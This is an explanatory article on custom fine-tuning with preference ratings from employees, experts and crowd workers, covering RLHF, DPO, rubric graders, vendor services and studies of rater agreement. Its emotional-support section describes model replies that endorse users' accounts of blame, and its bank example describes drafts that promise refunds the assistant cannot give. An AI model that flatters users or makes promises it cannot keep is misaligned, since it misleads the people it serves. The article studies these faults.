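# Company employees and domain experts as preference raters in custom fine-tuning

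## How staff ratings become model behavior

Custom fine-tuning is the further training of an existing language model on an organization's own examples, ratings or scoring rules. The organization usually starts with a general model built by another firm, such as one of OpenAI's GPT models or Google's Gemini, and adjusts it to write in a house style, follow company policy or handle specialist work. Much of what the organization wants is hard to define. Nobody can write a formula for a good reply to an angry customer, but most people who deal with angry customers can say which of two replies is better. That judgment, or a score a person gives a single reply, is a preference rating. Several training methods can use these ratings to change what the model writes.

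Large AI developers buy many of their ratings through labeling vendors or online platforms. The raters are often crowd workers, who are usually paid by the task or the hour and are not chosen for their knowledge of the subject. A bank or hospital that tunes a model can also use its own employees as in-house raters, or turn to domain experts, who have training or practical experience in the field the model's answers concern. These two groups only partly overlap, since many employees lack that expertise and many experts work elsewhere.

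### One complaint and two replies

In an invented example, a bank wants an assistant that drafts replies to complaints. A customer writes that her salary arrived late because the bank's payment system failed, and that the bank then charged her a £30 overdraft fee. She wants the money back. Engineers run the model twice on her message and get two different drafts, because the model picks its words partly at random. Reply A apologizes for the failure, says that a complaint handler will check the fee against the payment record within five working days, and explains how to reach the ombudsman if she dislikes the outcome. Reply B is shorter and warmer, and promises that the £30 will be in her account tonight.

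A complaint handler with ten years in the job picks A because the assistant cannot issue refunds and she knows that a broken promise produces a second complaint. Someone who has never worked in a bank might well pick B, which reads better.

Her choice then becomes a line in a file. In OpenAI's format, the line holds the customer's message, the preferred reply and the non-preferred reply, with no field for her reason. Some rating screens also record how strongly the rater prefers a reply. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale that runs from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", and an eight-point scale that doesn't allow ties. But developers commonly reduce these ratings to A or B before training, so a preference based on taste can end up with the same weight as one based on a false promise in the other reply.

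The bank gathers several hundred such choices and trains the model on them. When another customer complains the next month about a charge for a replacement card, the tuned model says a handler will check the charge and gives a date, where the untuned model would have promised a refund. The tuned model may also have picked up unintended habits. If the careful replies in the file also tended to be long and a little cold, it will drift toward long, cold replies, because the file doesn't separate the handler's reason for preferring a reply from everything else the preferred replies had in common. Lambert lists a bias toward wordiness among the faults that pass from ratings into models, along with prefix bias, where the opening of a reply disproportionately affects the rater's choice.

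Ratings also become less useful when the base model changes. Lambert reports that preference training works best when the rated replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one, because each model family has its own writing patterns. A bank that switches to a new base model therefore has good reason to ask its handlers for new ratings.

### Scoring new replies with a reward model

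The oldest common method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Thinking Machines' *Learning from Preferences*, part of the manual for a commercial tuning service, describes three stages: supervised fine-tuning on written examples, training a reward model, and reinforcement learning. A reward model is a second model that engineers train on the ratings until it can score replies that no person has rated. During reinforcement learning, the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. The handler may have compared four hundred pairs, while the reward model scores many thousands of replies that she never sees.

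To get from choices to scores, engineers usually assume a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each reply has a hidden reward, r, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B depends only on the difference between the two rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

If A and B have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is one half. If 80% of ratings favor A, setting that chance to 0.8 gives exp(−(rA − rB)) = 1/0.8 − 1 = 0.25, so the fitted gap rA − rB is ln 4, or about 1.39. Only gaps between rewards are meaningful, because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. If the ratings are unanimous, the best-fitting gap is infinite, and only the influence of other pairs and the limits on training keep the fitted gap finite.

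In practice, one person often rates each pair once, and the reward model pools information from similar pairs where it can. This makes it easy to overlook the formula's main assumption, that all raters share a single scale and differ only by random variation. If eight of ten people prefer A, the gap between the two scores is ln 4 whether the two dissenters were careless or were the only ones who knew the rules on overdraft fees. The formula can't distinguish these cases, so whoever collects the ratings has to deal with the difference beforehand.

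### Training directly on the pairs

Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the reward model. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 6* dates the method to May 2023 and says it took people until about that fall to find data and settings that made it work. Thinking Machines describes DPO as simpler than classical RLHF and needing less compute, which explains much of its appeal to companies without a research team.

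DPO calculates the reward from the model's own probabilities. A reply's reward is β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the model in training to its probability under the starting model. (A further term is the same for both replies in a pair and cancels out.) With this reward in the Bradley–Terry formula, training can work on the pairs directly, making preferred replies more likely relative to rejected ones.

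The number β controls how far the ratings can move the model. To fit an 80–20 split, the odds of A over B have to grow by a factor of 4 raised to the power 1/β. That factor is 16 when β is 0.5 and about a million when β is 0.1. Because a reply contains many words, a shift of 15% at each of a hundred words is enough to produce the larger factor. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using preference tuning* recommends values between 0.01 and 0.5, while OpenAI accepts anything from 0 to 2 or picks a value automatically. Both companies describe a high β as the cautious setting because it keeps the model closer to its earlier behavior. So an engineer who may never have read a complaint decides how much weight the handlers' ratings get relative to the base model's existing behavior.

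### Automated judges and rubrics

Expert time is expensive, so some companies use it to correct an automated judge, a language model with written instructions for grading replies. *Align judges with humans*, from the data-platform company Databricks, describes one such procedure. The judge grades a batch of outputs, domain experts review and correct its grades, and an optimizer rewrites the judge's instructions until its grades are closer to theirs. The procedure needs at least ten corrected examples and works better with 50 to 100. Databricks, which sells this product, reports a 30 to 50 percent gain in agreement with human assessments over an uncorrected judge.

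Databricks advises customers to include several experts for varied perspectives. But its sample code for checking the corrected judge compares the judge's grade on each example with only the first human grade it finds. If two experts disagreed, the check uses whichever grade comes first in the record.

A judge of this sort can monitor a finished assistant, and it can also supply the reward in training, as in reinforcement learning against expert labels or rubrics. A rubric is a list of explicit criteria that a person or program uses to score a reply. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a version in which the model produces several replies to each prompt, a grader gives each a number, and training shifts the model toward the replies that scored higher. OpenAI's worked example gives half the credit for an exact match with a reference verdict ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and half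 for an explanation that another language model scores between 0 and 1.

The bank could apply this method by having handlers label each past complaint "refund", "no refund" or "escalate" and write a short example explanation. Suppose the assistant then drafts four replies to one complaint. The first has the right verdict and a full explanation, so it scores 1.0. The second has the right verdict and half an explanation and scores 0.75. The third has the wrong verdict and half an explanation and scores 0.25, and the fourth scores 0. Amazon's service uses an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, which compares each reply with others to the same prompt. The first two drafts are above the average of 0.5, so they become more likely, and the other two become less likely. If all four drafts had the same score, the model would learn nothing from them, which is why OpenAI warns that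 a model that never succeeds at a task cannot improve by this method. OpenAI also warns against tasks that reward lucky guesses, which would be a problem for the bank because there are only three verdicts to choose from.

The vendors disagree about when this method suits a task. OpenAI tells customers to check first whether qualified experts working independently reach the same answers, and to revise the task if they don't. Microsoft reserves the method for questions that expert evaluators would consistently agree on. *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also recommends it for subjective work such as content moderation and creative writing, with a model as the judge. A model judge always returns a number, so training can run even where experts would disagree. The number then depends on whoever wrote the judge's instructions,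 and the training does not record the disagreement.

### What companies can buy in 2026

OpenAI did much to popularize fine-tuning as a service but is now leaving the business. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organizations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on May 7, 2026, and active customers can start new jobs until January 6, 2027. o4-mini, the only model open to OpenAI's reinforcement method, was scheduled to shut down on October 23, 2026. GPT-4.1 and its tuned versions are scheduled to shut down on January 14, 2027, so a company that tuned GPT-4.1 at OpenAI in early December could use the result for about six weeks.

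Microsoft still sells tuning of OpenAI models. Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* lists DPO for GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 family, and reinforcement fine-tuning for o4-mini and GPT-5. The GPT-5 option moved in May 2026 from a private trial to what Microsoft (2026) calls gated general availability. The same catalogue lists Ministral-3B, from the French developer Mistral, for supervised fine-tuning only. A handler's comparison of two replies therefore cannot be used directly to train that model there, though a reply she wrote herself could be.

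Google sells both main methods for Gemini. Google Cloud's *About reinforcement learning fine-tuning for Gemini models* describes training against a reward function that the customer defines. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* record that this became available in the web console, as a preview, on September 15, 2026. Amazon's Bedrock automates reinforcement fine-tuning for Amazon's own Nova 2 Lite, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. Amazon's SageMaker offers more methods. AWS's *Customization techniques* lists supervised tuning, DPO, and reinforcement learning with either a code check or a model judge. AWS says SageMaker also lets customers keep the resulting weights.

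Thinking Machines, the startup of former OpenAI technology chief Mira Murati, opened its Tinker service in October 2025. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines launches Tinker language model fine-tuning service* (2025) explains that Tinker keeps the original model's parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones, which lowers hardware costs. Thinking Machines' *Get Started* covers supervised, reinforcement and preference training, with each comparison labeled A, B or tie. Tinker's recipes include the full three-stage method with a separate reward model, which OpenAI and Microsoft don't offer among their standard options.

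| Seller | Training on preferred and rejected pairs | Reinforcement learning against a grader | Suggested amount of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Existing customers only, until January 6, 2027 | o4-mini only, with a shutdown date of October 23, 2026 | Several dozen to a few hundred examples (reinforcement) |
| Microsoft | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 family | o4-mini; GPT-5 with gated access | 50 to start, hundreds or thousands for best results |
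| Google Cloud | Gemini | Gemini (console version in preview) | At least 100 to 500 (preference tuning) |
| AWS | SageMaker | Bedrock and SageMaker | 100 to 200 to start (Bedrock) |
| Thinking Machines | Open models on Tinker | Open models on Tinker | No figure |

### Why a few raters count for so much

The last column of the table shows why the choice of raters matters more for a bank than for a large AI developer. Lambert describes a vendor contract of about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, as small. A company that needs 200 examples to start can get them from five employees in a few afternoons.

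Suppose the bank's five raters judge equal shares of the comparisons. Four have no preference about whether a reply should admit fault in its first line, and their choices split evenly. The fifth always prefers the admission. Replies that admit fault then win 60% of the comparisons, and the Bradley–Terry gap is ln 1.5, or about 0.41. If one rater among two hundred had the same habit and the rest split evenly, the share would be 50.25% and the gap 0.01, so one person's habit has about forty times as much effect on the gap in the team of five.

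Small samples also make the fitted numbers unstable. With ten ratings, an eight-to-two split gives a gap of 1.39, and changing a single rating moves it to 0.85 or 2.20. Ratings are even more concentrated within a topic. Of 500 complaints, perhaps 20 concern a dead customer's account, and the bank will sensibly send all 20 to the one colleague who handles bereavement. Her choices are then the only tuning data on the subject. This arrangement works very well when her judgment is right, but no other ratings will correct her mistakes.

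More data would dilute each person's influence, but companies have a reason to limit how much they use. Microsoft warns that a model trained on a large body of internal data may perform worse than expected if the company has not first pruned the data to the best examples. Pruning also requires judging quality, and usually even fewer people do it.

### Employed or outside, expert or not

Employment and expertise vary separately among raters, although project plans tend to treat them as one by referring to "our experts." They also affect ratings differently. Expertise affects whether a rater can see that a confident reply is wrong, while employment affects what she stands to gain or lose, whom she learned her habits from, and which internal documents she has read.

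| | Expert in the field of the answers | Not expert in that field |
|---|---|---|
| **Employed by the tuning company** | Senior complaint handler; the bank's consumer-credit lawyer | Engineer on the tuning project; marketing manager; new trainee |
| **Outside the company** | Contracted specialist, such as a former ombudsman's investigator | Most crowd workers; general staff of a labeling vendor |

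Vendor staff count as outsiders to the bank because the vendor employs them. Many are generalists, but vendors also supply specialists. Lambert notes that buyers must book labeling work in mathematics and coding weeks ahead. A crowd worker may happen to be a retired banker, but the platform did not choose her for that, and the bank would probably never find out.

Expertise also depends on the question. The right handler to judge a reply about overdraft fees may know no more about mortgage law than a customer does. Knowing the company is also different from knowing the field. A trainee can tell that a reply cites a form the bank withdrew last year, while the former investigator cannot, despite knowing far more about complaints.

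Customers belong on the chart too, mostly among the outside non-experts. Microsoft notes that companies often already have preference data from user logs, comparisons of product versions, or smaller annotation efforts. If the bank tunes on logs of which drafts pleased customers, those customers become raters without being asked, and many of them will have liked drafts that promised money tonight.

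### Rating, writing and setting the guidelines

Besides rating responses, people may shape a tuned model by writing example answers for supervised fine-tuning. Someone also has to write the guidelines that raters use to judge what counts as good.

Rating is the easiest to staff. Lambert says a core intuition behind preference data is that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one. But a rater can only choose among the model's drafts. Suppose the late salary also made the customer miss her rent, and the bank ought to cover her landlord's charge. If neither draft mentions the rent, a handler who rates them can only pick the less incomplete reply, while a handler who writes the answer herself can add what is missing.

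In practice, a rating can also serve as an example for the model to imitate. Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models* strongly recommends supervised tuning on the preferred replies before preference tuning, and OpenAI gives similar advice. If the bank does this, it uses the handler's choice both as a text to imitate and as a preference. She may have picked reply A only because B was worse, but the model still learns to reproduce A, including its flaws. Lambert also raises a question he credits to the researcher John Schulman, which is whether the person who wrote the prompt should rate the replies. She may favor the one that agrees with her.

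A guideline affects more choices than any single rating does. Suppose a bank manager adds the line "prefer replies that do not admit fault before an investigation". Every conscientious rater will then reverse their choices on a whole class of complaints, even if they think a bank at fault should say so. An engineer looking only at the ratings file could not tell which choices came from the raters' own experience and which from the manager's instruction.

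With an automated grader, the guidelines can become the reward without a rater in between. In OpenAI's worked example, the grader's instructions include a scoring scale and the security policy of a fictional company, Copernicus. For a question about European data-protection law, a reply that correctly says Copernicus follows it earns 0.75 because it leaves out the compliance reports that customers can request. A reply that mentions them earns 1.0. A model trained on those scores would learn the rubric writer's preference for mentioning the reports, though many customers would be content with the shorter answer and some would prefer it.

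## What domain experts see that crowd workers miss

In the bank example, the complaint handler rejected the warmer reply because she knew the assistant could not issue refunds. Experts like her do well on some measures of rating quality but add little on others. Researchers have used very different measures, including other experts' opinions, the habits of one firm's staff, how well readers understood a text, and whether they liked it.

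### Bridgewater's investors and the vendors' labels

In June 2026 the hedge fund Bridgewater published an account of a project that started with labels from non-experts and later relied on its own investors. Thinking Machines Lab's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks* describes the work, which ran on the lab's Tinker service. Bridgewater wanted a model to sort the articles, research and emails its investors receive every day, and tested models on six tasks.

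| Material | What the model has to decide | Kind of label |
|---|---|---|
| Financial articles | Is this relevant to a senior investment professional? | Category |
| Central bank documents | Does this signal where interest rates are heading? | Category |
| Research documents | Does this help answer a particular investor's question? | Category |
| Regular research reports | Is there new analysis among the boilerplate, and on which page does it end? | Category and boundary |
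| Documents | Where does the boilerplate begin? | Boundary |
| Emails | Where does the boilerplate begin? | Boundary |

Bridgewater first bought labels from vendors whose staff were not finance experts. Models trained on those labels did badly, and after reading the models' reasoning, the team concluded that many of the labels were wrong. Asking investors to relabel everything would have been expensive, so the team trained a model on the vendor labels and ran it on the same documents. Wherever the model's answer differed from the label, an investor reviewed the document. The team reasoned that if a model can't reproduce a label from its own training data, either the case is hard or the label is wrong.

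This routing scheme is cheap and easy to copy, but it mostly catches mistakes that are inconsistent with the other labels. Suppose the vendors' staff had marked every article about a small stock-market listing as relevant. The model would have learned that rule, its predictions would have matched the labels, and no investor would have seen those articles. The small listing is an example from Bridgewater's *Learning to Replicate Expert Judgment in Financial Tasks*, the fund's own version of the account. Such an article is clearly about finance but of little interest to a fund that invests based on broad economic trends. A company could look for consistent mistakes like this by also sending its experts a random sample of the items where the model's predictions match the labels.

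The team tuned Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Tuning raised its average accuracy over the six tasks from 44.8% to 84.7%. The best frontier model tested scored 78.2%, so the tuned model made about 30% fewer mistakes, at roughly a fourteenth of the cost per task. The investors had set 80% as the level at which they would trust a system in their daily work.

The investors' knowledge also improved the models' results without tuning. Versions of Gemini, Claude and GPT averaged about 50% with a bare description of each task. Instructions written by the experts, along with some reframing of the tasks, raised that to the mid-70s. So the investors could put a good deal of their judgment into words, even though the team argues for tuning because the most important judgments are the hardest to articulate.

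It is also unclear how much of the final score came from correcting the labels. When the team removed parts of its training method one at a time, accuracy fell as low as 72.2%, below the best frontier model. But the team didn't publish a run with the full method and the uncorrected vendor labels.

Accuracy here meant agreement with Bridgewater's investors, so where they had a house view, an outsider who didn't share it counted as wrong. Bridgewater calls the data "investor-taste labels". Because the investors were both experts and insiders, the project can't show whether equally experienced investors from another fund would have produced equally useful labels. This hardly matters for sorting Bridgewater's reading, since its investors will read the results. But the project did not test whether agreeing with them leads to better investments.

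The project's labels recorded categories and page boundaries, not choices between two replies. An expert can often point to a right answer for labels like these. The result is good evidence for using experts on that sort of work, but only indirect evidence about preference pairs.

The numbers come from an evaluation by two companies with an interest in the result, as The Decoder's *GPT and Claude failed Bridgewater's finance tests* points out. They also date quickly, since the only GPT versions the account names are 5.2 and 5.4, and OpenAI has released newer models. The team noted that GPT 5.4 cost 43% more than 5.2 but was only marginally more accurate, and took this as a sign that newer models were not improving rapidly at the work. Two neighboring versions of one model are weak evidence for that, and 78.2% is best read as a score for models available by June 2026.

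### When both groups rate the same replies

A cleaner test has experts and crowd workers compare the same pairs of replies. In the public dataset MultiPref, two ordinary crowd workers and two screened experts rated each pair. The dataset covers 5,323 prompts and 227 workers, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which used it to train reward models. The experts were recruited externally, so employment doesn't complicate the result.

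In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) measured how often domain experts and crowd workers reached different verdicts. The two experts on an item disagreed with each other about half the time, so Jha's main analysis kept only the 2,885 comparisons on which each group was unanimous. The groups still differed on 23.6% of these. They picked opposite winners on 9.2%, and on the other 14.4% one group called a tie while the other picked a winner. Jha regards 9.2% as a floor because unanimous items tend to be easier, but that depends on how split votes are counted. Across the full dataset, the rate of opposite winners is 2.5% if every split counts as a tie and 29.8% under another rule.

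MultiPref has no answer key, so nobody can say how often the experts were right in these reversals. Some reversals must also be due to chance, since two pairs of crowd workers, each unanimous, would sometimes contradict each other too. Jha could not measure how often, because MultiPref has only one such pair per item. MT-Bench, a second dataset in the paper, gives more reason for caution because its creators and the experts they recruited named opposite winners on 8.5% of 246 comparable items. Both groups knew the material, yet they contradicted each other about as often as the experts and crowd workers did in MultiPref.

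Jha then used each group's labels to rank the six models in MultiPref by how often they won, and the two rankings were identical. But a ranking depends only on totals, and many individual verdicts can change without changing a total. Identical rankings therefore don't show that a company can replace experts with cheaper crowd workers.

Suppose the bank compares models X and Y on 100 complaints, and its handlers prefer X's reply on 60 of them. Crowd workers also prefer X on 60, but they choose Y on ten fee complaints where the handlers chose X, because Y promises a refund, and X on ten mortgage complaints where the handlers chose Y, because X's replies are shorter. X wins 60 to 40 either way, but twenty labels differ, and a reward model trained on the crowd's labels would learn to favor replies that promise refunds. Jha tested no reward models and only conjectures that they are vulnerable,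 but the mechanism is straightforward, since reward models learn from individual comparisons.

The identical rankings were also partly luck. When Jha switched from one group's labels to the other's, the change in the gap between two models' win rates had a standard deviation of 2.6 percentage points. The closest pair were 0.8 points apart, so they had a 38% chance of swapping places. Jha put the chance of at least one change in the six-model ranking at 28%. With ten models spread over the same range, it would be 86%, and with twenty it would be nearly certain. By the same arithmetic, a company choosing between two versions of its tuned model one point apart would have about a 35% chance of getting the opposite answer from the other group of raters.

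Replacing human raters with an automated judge doesn't avoid the choice between experts and crowd workers. Jha had three open-weight models, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Google's Gemma family, judge 2,500 comparisons each, with the replies shown in both orders. All three agreed more with the crowd than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points on items where the judge gave the same verdict in both orders. Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowd ratings, but could not check. This difference is small next to the judges' other faults, since even the most consistent one reversed its verdict on 23.7% of items when the replies were swapped. Still, a bank that pays for its handlers' ratings and then hands the work to an uncorrected judge may drift back toward the crowd's preferences.

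### Expertise, time and procedure

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) asked professional translators to re-rank leading entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual machine-translation evaluation. Crowd workers' ratings had placed a human translation below all eight machine systems in the official Chinese–English comparison, but the professionals placed it above all of them.

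Those crowd workers were at a disadvantage because they had compared each entry with another English translation and had never seen the Chinese source. So Freitag and colleagues also gave new groups of crowd workers and professionals the same seven-point scale, from 0 to 6. The professionals ranked the two human translations first and second out of ten, while the crowd workers ranked them second and seventh and gave nearly every entry an average of about 5. For English–German, crowd workers ranked a deliberately free paraphrase below two of the machine systems, while the professionals ranked it above all of them. The researchers suspect that crowd workers prefer literal translations because these are easier to check. Part of the difference may also come from the number of raters, since three professionals but only one crowd worker rated each passage.

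Later work suggests that a better procedure can make up for some missing expertise. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) had raters mark every error in a passage before scoring it. With this method, bilingual speakers and translators with no special training in error classification agreed with a high-quality reference ranking on 94.9% of pairs of systems. Professionals experienced in a more elaborate method did no better. Such experts can cost twice as much, so the cheaper group was good value for ranking systems.

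In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) compared three groups on English–Russian translations. The middle group, which is especially relevant to companies, consisted of in-house evaluators who were native Russian speakers with strong English but were not required to have a translation degree or experience as translators.

| Raters | Median time per translation | Errors marked per passage |
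|---|---|---|
| Original WMT raters | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

The biggest increase in marked errors came before the professionals were involved. The in-house evaluators followed the same basic procedure as the WMT raters and marked five times as many errors. They also spent over four times as long and had extra examples in their instructions, so care and guidance may account for much of the improvement. Each group missed errors that the other found. The in-house evaluators marked only 52% of the errors the professionals marked, and the professionals marked only 65% of the errors the in-house evaluators marked. The professionals also used a different rating form and earned twice the hourly wage, so it is impossible to isolate the effect of their training.

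Another problem with counting errors is that nobody outside the study confirmed that the marked errors were real. Popov and colleagues acknowledge that they have no objective measure of rating quality and rely on indirect signs such as time spent and overlap between raters. Their professionals also reached a more mixed verdict than the 2021 professionals did, scoring the two best machine systems above the human translation for accuracy but preferring the human translation for fluency.

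### Faults that feel like help

Research on emotional support shows in more detail what lay raters overlook. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 reply to Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. The model answered each post in its default manner, as a close friend and as a therapist. The researchers studied endorsement, meaning agreement with the writer's account of what happened or who was to blame. A reply can endorse someone's anger at a sister, for example, while sounding calm and kind.

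Two raters from a university counseling program marked 60 of the replies. The researchers also recruited 94 American adults online, gave them a simplified version of the same definitions and had about three of them rate each reply. By majority vote, the lay raters spotted 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both trained raters had marked. They rated the default, friend and therapist replies almost equally helpful, at 2.73, 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. The friend replies contained more endorsement than the therapist replies, so those helpfulness scores would have given a company almost no signal for tuning the model away from endorsement.

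The two trained raters' judgments are an uncertain standard because they agreed only moderately about endorsement, scoring 0.40 on a measure where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With only 30 instances, the true detection rate could plausibly be between 42% and 75%. Endorsement is also sometimes the right response, for instance to someone who really has been treated unfairly. Chi and colleagues did not track whether the replies harmed anyone.

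Two automated judges in this study tracked the trained raters' average on endorsement more closely (0.63 and 0.65) than the lay raters' average did (0.41). Jha found that judges lean toward the crowd, but Jha asked them for an overall preference, whereas Chi and colleagues gave their judges definitions of nine behaviors that they had worked out with a clinical psychologist. A company with only a few hours of an expert's time may get more from it by having the expert write such definitions than rate replies one at a time.

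Other health and safety studies support the same conclusion with weaker evidence. In *Assessing LLM Response Quality in the Context of Technology-Facilitated Abuse* (2026), lay participants' ratings did not differ significantly between answers that experts considered perfect and answers they considered imperfect. Experts had called only 22 answers perfect, so the study could have missed a modest difference. *Between Knowledge and Care* (2026), on AI advice about type 2 diabetes, suggests why the groups diverge. Physicians looked for missing warnings and ways that incomplete advice might harm a patient who acted on it. Patients compared the advice with having no information, and most fluent advice looks good by that standard. But the patients and physicians did not rate the same outputs, so the study is better evidence of what each group looks for than of how often they would disagree.

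### What experts do away from the rating screen

An expert's ratings can also be worse than her everyday work. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months observing a US hospital's radiology department as its managers assessed five AI tools (*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, 2021). The developers had reported high accuracy, measured mostly against labels from qualified physicians, but none of the tools met expectations in the hospital's own trials.

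The managers found that the experts had labeled the data under conditions no radiologist would accept. For one breast-cancer tool, the labelers had seen only the current mammogram. In practice, radiologists compare it with the patient's earlier images, and the profession regards failing to do so as malpractice. The developers had left out the earlier images to make the comparison between the software and the humans fair. Another tool based its diagnosis on two cropped ultrasound images, without clinical details that the hospital's radiologists considered very important.

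Lebovitz and colleagues describe this as a gap between "know-what", the answer an expert can write on a label, and "know-how", the practices she uses to reach an answer she can trust. The labels contained only the know-what. The managers still continued with three of the tools, partly because of how they planned to use them. The chest X-ray tool, for example, would only move urgent cases up the queue, and radiologists would still make the diagnoses.

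These tools classified images, but a rating screen for text can create the same gap. The bank's complaint handler would normally open the payment record, look for earlier complaints and perhaps ring the payments team. On the rating screen, she sees only a message and two drafts. If both drafts sound plausible and the right answer depends on the record, she has to guess, much as a crowd worker would. The bank could fix this by showing her the record, which is easier to do for an employee than for an outside specialist because customer records are confidential.

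### Taste, tone and clarity

Experts can also agree about things that customers don't care about. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked 28 readers from graduate creative-writing programs and 516 college-educated general readers to compare pairs of short passages in the styles of well-known authors, one by a trained writer and the other by an AI model. When the AI had only a prompt and some examples, the trained readers strongly preferred the human writing. Their odds ratio of 0.13 on writing quality means they chose the AI passage about a quarter of the time, while general readers chose it somewhat more than half the time.

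The trained readers also agreed with each other much more than the general readers, at 0.41 against 0.08 on the chance-corrected scale. That suggests they shared a standard, which included avoiding cliché. But the standard may partly reflect professional taste, since these readers had also written the human passages, though nobody judged their own. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on an author's complete works, both groups preferred the AI on quality, in about 58% of comparisons for the trained readers and 70% for the general ones. A literary publisher would have good reason to follow the preferences of the 28 trained readers, while a company that writes for the general public might reasonably follow those of the 516 general readers.

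Seniority also matters. In *Complementary Human-AI Clinical Reasoning in Ophthalmology* (2025), eye doctors compared answers from Google's medical system AMIE with answers by the doctors who had written the cases, without knowing which was which. Residents preferred AMIE in 67% of comparisons, fellows in 55% and consultants in 36%. A hospital that asked for "doctors" to rate its model could therefore find a preference for or against the model, depending on how senior the raters were. Preference ratings alone can't show whether the consultants noticed faults that their juniors missed or preferred answers that resembled their own.

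Companies may gain very little by paying experts to judge tone. In *Can LLMs Address Mental Health Questions?* (2025), both therapists and general users rated AI answers above therapists' answers. The lay raters in the study by Chi and colleagues missed much of the endorsement, but they detected 86% of the soothing behavior that both trained raters had marked, although they also saw soothing in many places where the trained raters did not. Customers may also have clear preferences of their own. In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026), an Australian survey, 195 of 275 people said they would rather receive an AI-written summary of a medical consultation than a clinician's, and some mentioned its warmer tone. They saw only one summary of each kind, and their preference doesn't show which was more accurate.

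Experts may even judge clarity poorly, because they tend to notice what an answer leaves out. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), a small study, five physicians and ten laypeople rated chatbots' answers to medical questions. The ChatGPT answers that physicians scored as more complete and accurate were harder for the laypeople to understand. A complaint handler might likewise prefer a reply that sets out every exception to the refund rule but leaves the customer unsure whether she will get her £30.

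Asking customers which reply is clearer doesn't fully solve this either. *ReLay* (2026), a study of plain-language medical summaries, cites work by Guo and colleagues in which readers understood human-written summaries better than AI-written ones, even though they rated the two about equally. The bank would learn more by giving a few customers the draft and asking them what happens next, and when.

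## Why experts disagree with one another

Experts often disagree about which reply is better, so hiring them does not settle the question. In MultiPref, for instance, paired experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. A company that trains on such ratings needs to know why its experts disagree, because adding raters or improving the instructions reduces only some kinds of disagreement.

### Four sources of disagreement

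Kraus and Kroll (2025), in *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, divide disagreement into noise and signal. Noise comes from inattention, mistakes and unclear guidelines, while signal comes from the raters' own beliefs and experience. A company can use a finer division, because a careless click and a badly worded guideline need different fixes. Suppose two of the bank's handlers choose different drafts for the customer with the overdraft fee. Their disagreement could have any of four causes.

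| Source | What happened at the bank | What more raters do | What better instructions do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slip | One handler clicked B but meant A | Outvote the mistake | Help a little |
| Ambiguous item | The message doesn't make clear whether the bank or the employer delayed the salary | Reveal that the case is unclear | Help little without the missing facts |
| Differently read criterion | The guidelines ask for a "prompt resolution", which one handler took to mean a quick answer and the other a quick refund | Reveal which reading is more common | Remove most of the disagreement |
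| Different professional values | One handler thinks a bank should admit fault at once, and the other thinks it should investigate first | Reveal how many people hold each view | Make the ratings uniform without changing anyone's mind |

Adding raters greatly reduces errors from slips. If each handler slips on 10% of items, independently of the others, a majority of three is wrong on only 2.8%. For the other sources of disagreement, adding raters mostly shows how large the disagreement is without resolving it. If half the profession would admit fault at once and half would investigate first, a hundred handlers will split roughly evenly, and the majority will depend on which hundred the bank asked.

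An ambiguous item needs more information, such as the payment record that shows who delayed the salary. Instructions work best when handlers interpret the criteria differently. They can also get handlers with different values to agree, as when the bank's manager told raters to prefer replies that don't admit fault.

All four sources of disagreement look the same in the ratings file, as one vote for A and one for B. The bank could learn more by asking handlers for their reasons, or by giving them the same item again a few weeks later. Handlers will usually repeat a rating they believe in, but they will rarely make the same mistake twice.

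Instructions can also be too strict. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of UCLA researchers who sorted television programs by type of violence and worked hard to make their coders agree. The coders did agree, but they put *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime show *Walker, Texas Ranger*, which few viewers would have done.

### Percent agreement, kappa, alpha and the intraclass correlation

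Inter-rater reliability is how consistently different raters give the same item the same rating. The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two raters match. It can be misleadingly high when raters would often have matched by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. If p is the observed agreement and e is the agreement expected by chance, then

kappa = (p − e) / (1 − e)

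Suppose two handlers check the same 100 drafts and each passes 80 as fit to send. They both pass 70, both fail 10, and disagree on the other 20, so their observed agreement, p, is 0.80. If each had picked 80 drafts at random, both would have passed a draft with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64 and both would have failed it with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the agreement expected by chance, e, is 0.68. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

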